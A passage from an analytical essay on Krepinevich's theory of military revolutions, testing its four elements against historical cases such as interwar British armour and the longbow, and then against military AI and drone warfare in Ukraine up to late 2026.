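| An acceptable reorganization | British tanks, 1920s and 1930s | Army leaders rejected a force centered on all-tank units |
| A compatible national strategy | French tanks, 1920s and 1930s | A defensive strategy left no place for tank offensives |

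Four of the seven obstacles concern concepts or organization, which supports Krepinevich. But Hundley chose the examples to illustrate each obstacle, so they are weak evidence of how common each one is. In one example, Britain lost a large early lead in aircraft carriers. It carried out the first carrier air raid in 1914 and ended the First World War with nearly a dozen carriers, when no other navy had one. It then fell behind largely because of where it parked its aircraft, though Hundley notes that its carriers were also somewhat smaller.

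The last row of the table is harder to explain with the four-part scheme. French generals overlooked the tank offensive because of their strategy, not simple carelessness. The casualties of the First World War had convinced them that large offensives were no longer worth the losses, and they built their army and tank doctrine to suit that belief.

In his doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Kendrick Kuo (2022) argues that innovation is not a reliable measure of military power, and that the capabilities a force loses while innovating may matter as much as those it gains. Tuck (2023), writing for the US Army War College, describes Kuo's example of British armor. Between the wars, the British army set up an experimental mechanized force, ran innovative exercises and adopted a forward-looking doctrine of maneuver. But it fought poorly in North Africa in 1941–42 because it relied too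 much on tanks and too little on cooperation with other arms.

This is almost the opposite of Hundley's account, in which British leaders refused to change. Both accounts may be partly right if the army rejected the reformers' plans for the whole force but let their enthusiasm for tanks shape its armored units. Either way, Britain had new ideas and new formations and did not benefit. Krepinevich counts only changes that greatly raised effectiveness, so his list of revolutions excludes failures like this one. That does not refute him, but a general deciding whether to break up a proven formation needs to know how often the replacement turns out worse, and he can't learn that from a list of successes.

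### Why some forces do not reorganize

In Krepinevich's article, France's slow response to the Infantry Revolution looks like a failure to adapt. *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (Allen and Leeson, 2015) offers a political explanation. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, but a ruler who adopted it had to train many of his subjects to shoot, and ambitious nobles could then turn those archers against him. Allen and Leeson argue that only England was stable enough to take this risk, while the rulers of France and Scotland kept to the crossbow, an inferior weapon that was safer for them.

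England was only relatively stable, since it had a major popular revolt in 1381 and Henry IV seized the throne in 1399. But if the theory is right that French kings understood the longbow and feared rebellion more than defeat, better military thinking would not have helped them. Krepinevich could still attribute the battlefield results to organization, because England had a large pool of trained archers and France did not, but domestic politics would explain that difference.

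A few months before the article came out, Cooper wrote that almost everyone in the American debate accepted that a revolution involved more than technology, but few agreed on which of the four elements had priority or drove the rest. Krepinevich does not really settle this, since his claim about who gains could be true even if technology starts every revolution. He also treats new concepts and new organizations as a pair, although the evidence from 1940 is stronger for one than for the other.

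### The warning to the United States

The United States had strong advantages in technology and military systems in 1994, but Krepinevich thought it had yet to show that its armed forces could adapt well. He cited Britain, which quickly forfeited its early lead in tanks and carriers, as a warning. Rivals might specialize, follow a different path or buy cheap information technology on the civilian market. He called the belief that the revolution would move only at America's chosen pace "a dangerous delusion". He also suggested that American dominance would be safer in a mature period of warfare than in the early stages of a revolution.

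Events have partly proved him right. Overy judges that China and Russia have reduced the American lead in precision warfare to a slender one at best. But that took about three decades after the Gulf War, much longer than the four years that worried Tirpitz, so the case fits the warning better than the lesson that advantages keep getting shorter. One likely reason for the delay is that the United States had no serious military competitor in the 1990s.

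Andrew Bacevich, a retired US Army colonel, published a skeptical essay, *Preserving the well-bred horse*, in the same issue of The National Interest. He argued that institutions under pressure often embrace grand visions of change to protect what they already have. He did not doubt that officers sincerely believed in a military revolution, but he expected them to interpret it in ways that preserved what they most cherished in the status quo and to ignore changes that made them uncomfortable.

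Bacevich's objection is serious for a theory that depends on organizational change, because the organizations that must change also decide what counts as change. Krepinevich's definition partly addresses this, since a new slogan without new formations would not meet it. Hundley's findings five years later support Bacevich, at least for that period. The Pentagon had plenty of new technology and many competing concepts, but it was "a very long way" from new doctrine and force structure, and no service faced a challenge to what it already did best.

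### *The Origins of Victory*

Krepinevich expanded the argument in his 2023 book, *The Origins of Victory*. According to study notes on the book, technology creates a latent advantage, and the force that first turns it into a new way of war gets the reward. The book emphasizes learning, speed and new ways to measure performance more than the article did. It examines four cases in detail: the British navy's fast, heavily gunned battleships before the First World War, German air and tank warfare, the US Navy's carriers, and the American move to precision warfare after Vietnam.

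The smaller number of cases allows a closer look at how each force changed, but all four forces succeeded in changing. According to the same notes, Krepinevich defines military innovation as a major increase in effectiveness. That definition excludes Kuo's British tanks, so the book does not resolve the problem of harmful innovation. It does address a practical question that the article did not. Krepinevich asks whether forces can fit new technologies into their existing structures or need entirely new ones, according to Brown (2023) in *Book Review*.

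Overy, a historian of the Second World War, calls the book "intelligent and perceptive" and Krepinevich "a sure and scrupulous guide". He values its account of present-day competition more than its history, which he finds "far from clear-cut". The new British battleships led only to the indecisive battle of Jutland in 1916. Germany's lead in armored warfare was very short. Japan had a carrier fleet at Midway in 1942 and lost it to American dive bombers. Overy also doubts that precision weapons bring the quick results that Krepinevich expects, since neither Russia's war in Ukraine nor Israel's in Gaza had produced a clear victory.

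Jutland is weaker evidence against Krepinevich than Overy implies, because Germany had also built dreadnoughts and Krepinevich had said in 1994 that Britain's advantage was fleeting. Overy makes a stronger point when he cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to say that a country also had to supply the new technology in large quantities to succeed. Krepinevich allows for quantity under systems development, but he gives that element little weight in explaining who benefits. According to Overy, Krepinevich thinks that success depended above all on original thinkers and a clear operational concept, and that the American military now lacks both.

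## How well do the four elements work as a checklist for AI and drones?

Analysts have applied the four elements to artificial intelligence (AI) and drones much as Krepinevich applied them to the Gulf War, to judge a change still under way. By this checklist, AI clearly did not amount to a military revolution in 2022 and still does not, though less clearly. Analysts of drones in Ukraine have reached opposite conclusions from much the same facts, mostly because they disagree about what it takes to meet the checklist.

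### AI in 2022

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) scored American and Chinese military AI on each of the four elements in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*. CSET published the article in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Daniels judged the technology fast-moving but uneven. AI for language, vision and decision support often failed outside the conditions it was trained for, and an enemy could fool it. Armed forces were trying AI in many kinds of military systems, including those for robotics, maintenance, logistics and cyber operations, but the best-known American programs, such as a network to connect every service's sensors and weapons, were still young.

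He found even less under the other two elements. American operational concepts still centered on long-range fire and maneuver, with AI as an aid. Some Chinese strategists wrote about "intelligentization", a long-term vision of war in which AI would help dominate an enemy's perception and psychology. Neither country had changed its military organizations because of AI.

In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels thought AI was more likely to help complete the revolution in sensors and precision weapons that Soviet theorists had forecast than to start a new one. His assessment is easier to update than most because he also listed signs that would point to a bigger change, including dependable ways to test AI at scale and new doctrine that shapes training and force development.

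### AI in 2026

The Pentagon has announced a great deal since then, so the table separates what exists from what officials have ordered or planned.

| Element | Daniels in 2022 | In place by early December 2026 | Ordered or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological change | Fast but uneven | Much stronger models; AI that can steer a jammed drone to its target | New models in military use within 30 days of public release |
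| Systems development | Broad but immature | Maven Smart System, department-wide chatbots, AI-guided drones in Ukraine | AI agents for managing battles |
| Operational innovation | AI as an aid to existing concepts | No new American concept yet | AI leads in each service and command; quarterly progress reports |
| Organizational adaptation | None | A project team; new job specialties that the services are phasing in | Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027 |

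AI and drones now easily meet the technology element, but systems development is harder to judge. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to detect objects, and GenAI.mil, which gives all three million personnel access to commercial models such as Gemini and Grok. Maven is clearly a military system. GenAI.mil may save a lot of office time, but it is not obviously a step toward a new way of fighting.

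The better evidence on weapons comes from Ukraine. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026), in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, cite an estimate that one or two AI-guided drones can do what once took eight or nine. But the AI mostly helps with navigation and the final approach. Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, cautions that fully autonomous weapons are still immature and often disappoint in battle. He was Ukraine's defense minister in 2019–20 and has no obvious reason to play down the technology.

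The United States has pursued operational innovation mainly by ordering people to look for it. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on January 9. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told each service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI lead within 30 days. These officials are to develop AI and warfighting concepts together. Hegseth also threatened to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and wrote that the force must redesign its operational concepts as if today's AI had existed when it created them. Krepinevich would probably have approved of these orders, but they don't themselves provide a new operational concept.

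Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI is already changing command because it filters the information and options that reach commanders. Their first recommendation is to define in doctrine where AI may inform or speed up decisions. If they are right on both points, practice is changing before doctrine, as it did in the German army of 1940.

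The organizational plans are more concrete. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on September 30 and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes an October 1 order to create a matching Army command.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable for the new command from a November 30 memo. The team must consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and propose a first permanent commander by January 7. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo's signatories wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

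Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415, which he said an outnumbered English army won "with a new technology — the longbow", but English archers had already used the longbow against French cavalry at Crécy in 1346, during Krepinevich's Infantry Revolution. By 1415 England had a well-established supply of men who could shoot it, which is arguably a better case for a new command than the one Hegseth made.

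By the standard Krepinevich applied to the Gulf War, the United States has the technology and some of the systems but not yet the concept or the organization. Even the planned command would count only partly as an organizational change for AI, because it would cover drones and robots, many of which rely on human pilots.

### Is AI more like electricity?

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, suggest another reason why the last two elements are missing. They class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads into many uses, and has its full effect only after other technologies and working methods have adapted to it. They therefore expect its effects on war to be broad and to come late.

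Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, faster gun control, wireless and better submarines, but no single use was the revolution by itself. Electricity also made industry more productive, so it could make more weapons. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but factories did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged them around electric motors. If AI follows the same timetable, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

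Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Krepinevich about who benefits from new technology. He assumed that major rivals get it at about the same time. They argue that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a large civilian industry and many ordinary engineers. Before the First World War, Russia came fairly close to Britain in submarines but lagged far behind in electrical communications, because it had little electrical industry. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

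This is one historical case, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge some evidence that the delay between invention and impact is shrinking. The 2050s date looks late given how fast AI has improved since they wrote, although they warn against confusing fast technical progress with fast military adoption. Their argument is useful to anyone applying the checklist, because a user who waits for AI's equivalent of the panzer division could keep answering "no" for decades while AI gradually changes intelligence, logistics and communications.

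### Drones in Ukraine

Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth are the most emphatic that drone warfare is revolutionary, concluding that it is both a revolution in military affairs (RMA) and a military revolution. They sorted published work on the war and interviews with ten experts under the four elements, and found all four present. They held the interviews between March and July 2025, finding the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and they acknowledge that this is a small sample of Western military thinking.

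Some of the evidence is strong. Ukraine turned to first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, partly because Russia had at least four times as much artillery, according to one interviewee. The drones cost as little as $500. When jamming brought many of them down, Russia introduced drones that trail a fiber-optic cable and are unaffected by jamming, and both sides added AI guidance.

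The best example of a new concept is Ukraine's surprise attack on Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. The Ukrainians jammed the frequencies of Russian reconnaissance drones, then sent in attack drones before the Russians could change frequencies. They took about 500 square miles, though Russia later recaptured most of it with the help of fiber-optic drones and North Korean troops.

But Hoffman and colleagues conclude more than their test supports. They use "military revolution" in Knox and Murray's larger sense, a change that also remakes states and societies, but they test for it with Krepinevich's elements, which concern only armed forces. Finding all four elements could establish at most a revolution in military affairs (RMA).

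In *What Military Revolution?*, an article for the Marine Corps Association, retired Marine colonel Thomas Greenwood cites "Cavalry to Computer" and argues that drones have not brought about a military revolution. He relies on a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, which found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. Jamming, weather, terrain and pilot error all contributed. His main point is that neither side has been able to break through the other's defenses and keep advancing.

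Even at that failure rate, drones are very cheap for a precision weapon. A unit has to launch between two and a half and five drones for each one that arrives, so at $500 apiece, each arrival costs $1,250 to $2,500. Greenwood adds that the drones that did arrive could not destroy armored vehicles. That is hard to reconcile with *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz 2025), which quotes Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as crediting drones with two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed.

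Zagorodnyuk says yes, for a different reason. He thinks a revolution occurs when new technology makes established doctrine unreliable, and he argues that this has happened to air superiority. Western forces expect control of the sky to let their ground troops move freely. In Ukraine, an army can keep enemy aircraft away and still face thousands of small drones near the ground. These drones spot and strike large formations before they make contact with the enemy, so Russia now often attacks with a handful of soldiers at a time. He adds that Iran's drone attacks on American forces and Gulf states show that the problem extends beyond Ukraine.

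In May 2025, Salinas and LeVay called drones a military revolution. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (February 2026), they doubt it. They say the war had not changed, but one of them had spent months reading military history for his doctoral exams. They now compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they think dominated because the institutions that produced disciplined infantry had collapsed. On this view, drones do so well in Ukraine because Russia cannot coordinate infantry, tanks and aircraft, and a better army would drive off the drone pilots and keep moving.

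Russia's failed advance on Kyiv in 2022 gives this some support, since it happened before small attack drones were common. But the argument depends on what would happen if two large forces with drones met in the open before digging in, which Salinas and LeVay acknowledge hasn't happened yet. Zagorodnyuk could also reply that they have cause and effect backwards, and that drones are the reason armies in Ukraine can't maneuver. Wirtz thinks it is probably too early to judge how well drones would do against a fully capable combined-arms force, which seems right.

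### Counting elements or measuring a gain?

These authors could agree on every fact about the war and still disagree about whether there has been a military revolution, because they ask different questions. Hoffman and colleagues look for examples of each element. Greenwood looks for a large advantage over a particular enemy. Zagorodnyuk asks whether the old methods still work, while Salinas and LeVay ask whether the new ones would work against a more capable enemy.

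Krepinevich's definition requires a dramatic gain in effectiveness as well as the four elements, so finding examples of the elements is not enough. But Greenwood's standard for that gain is too strict for Krepinevich's own history. If stalemate rules out a revolution, Krepinevich would have to exclude the Land Warfare Revolution, which matured in 1914–18, when the armies of the Western Front were unable to break through.

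A fairer test would compare Ukraine's drone units with the same army before it had them. Zagorodnyuk comes close to this when he says that drone units make up 20 percent of the force and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. If so, each person in a drone unit accounts for about sixteen times as many casualties as each person elsewhere, which would satisfy even Krepinevich's "order of magnitude". But this overstates the drones' contribution, because other troops hold the line, supply the front and force the enemy into the open. An army made up only of drone pilots would not do sixteen times better. Zagorodnyuk's figure is also for casualties, whereas Greenwood measures ground.

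### Scoring the Unmanned Systems Forces

The elements have no thresholds either. Krepinevich required "a significant number" of systems but didn't specify how many, or how large an organizational change has to be. Under organizational adaptation, Hoffman and colleagues include a new branch of the armed forces, drone schools, rising production and crowdfunding. Production surely belongs under systems development. Crowdfunding could even count against adaptation, since an army that had fully adapted would presumably buy its own drones. Nine of the ten interviewees said crowdfunding helped units to get drones, but one said many units would have none without it, and another said it favored units with English speakers who are good at social media.

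Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are a much better candidate. Hoffman and colleagues date the branch to September 16, 2024, and report that it has the same rank as the special operations forces. The branch's commander became a deputy to the commander-in-chief. The table shows two ways of scoring the branch and the drone effort it belongs to.

| Test | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
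| Technological change | Pass: cheap drones, fiber-optic control, AI guidance | Pass |
| Systems development | Pass: Ukraine made over a million drones in 2024 | Pass on numbers, less clearly on reliability |
| Operational innovation | Pass: ambush drones, interceptors, "mother ships" | Uncertain: many new tactics, but Kursk is the clearest case of a concept for a whole operation, and most of its gains did not last |
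| Organizational adaptation | Pass: a new branch exists | Uncertain: the branch must make possible something the army could not do before |
| Large gain in effectiveness | Not asked | Plausible, but unproven |

AI and drones meet all four elements on a loose reading but only two on a strict one, and one of those two with reservations. The fourth element, organizational adaptation, is the most awkward to apply. Ukrainian units were fighting with drones well before September 2024, so the new drone branch can't have been necessary for what they had achieved by then. Zagorodnyuk attributes much of the innovation to ordinary brigades, which repair and modify their own drones and pass on improvements through personal contacts. The organization that mattered most may therefore have been a loose network of workshops and drone teams, which the new branch may have consolidated afterwards, much as siege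 trains did for the Artillery Revolution.

The strict reading isn't always right, because a planner who waits for proof of every element may prepare too late. Zagorodnyuk explicitly warns against waiting for agreement on doctrine. But under a loose reading, almost any active army would meet the checklist. Even the Pentagon would already count as having adapted its organization, because it has a project team and some new job titles.

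### What to settle before scoring

Most of these disagreements would be easier to resolve if analysts answered a few questions before looking at the evidence:

1. What exactly is the technology? "AI" could mean office chatbots, target detection or a drone that finishes its own attack, and each would get a different score.
2. Whose elements count? Ukraine's brigades, Russia's fiber-optic drones and a planned American headquarters do not add up to one force with all four.
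3. How much is enough? For systems, this could be a share of frontline units. For organization, it could be a working formation that has trained or fought with the new concept, which would exclude memos and target dates.
4. What should the gain be compared with, and in what units? Casualties, ground taken and cost per target can give different answers, and so can comparing a force with its enemy or with its own past.
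5. Is this a new revolution or more of an old one? Daniels saw AI as likely to extend the precision revolution, and Wirtz sees drones as its next phase. Zagorodnyuk agrees that drones grew out of it, but thinks that making precision cheap enough to use in huge numbers has changed the logic.
6. What would count as a "no"? For the United States, one good candidate is an Autonomous Warfare Command that opens on schedule in October 2027, buys a great many drones, and still has no new idea of how to fight with them.
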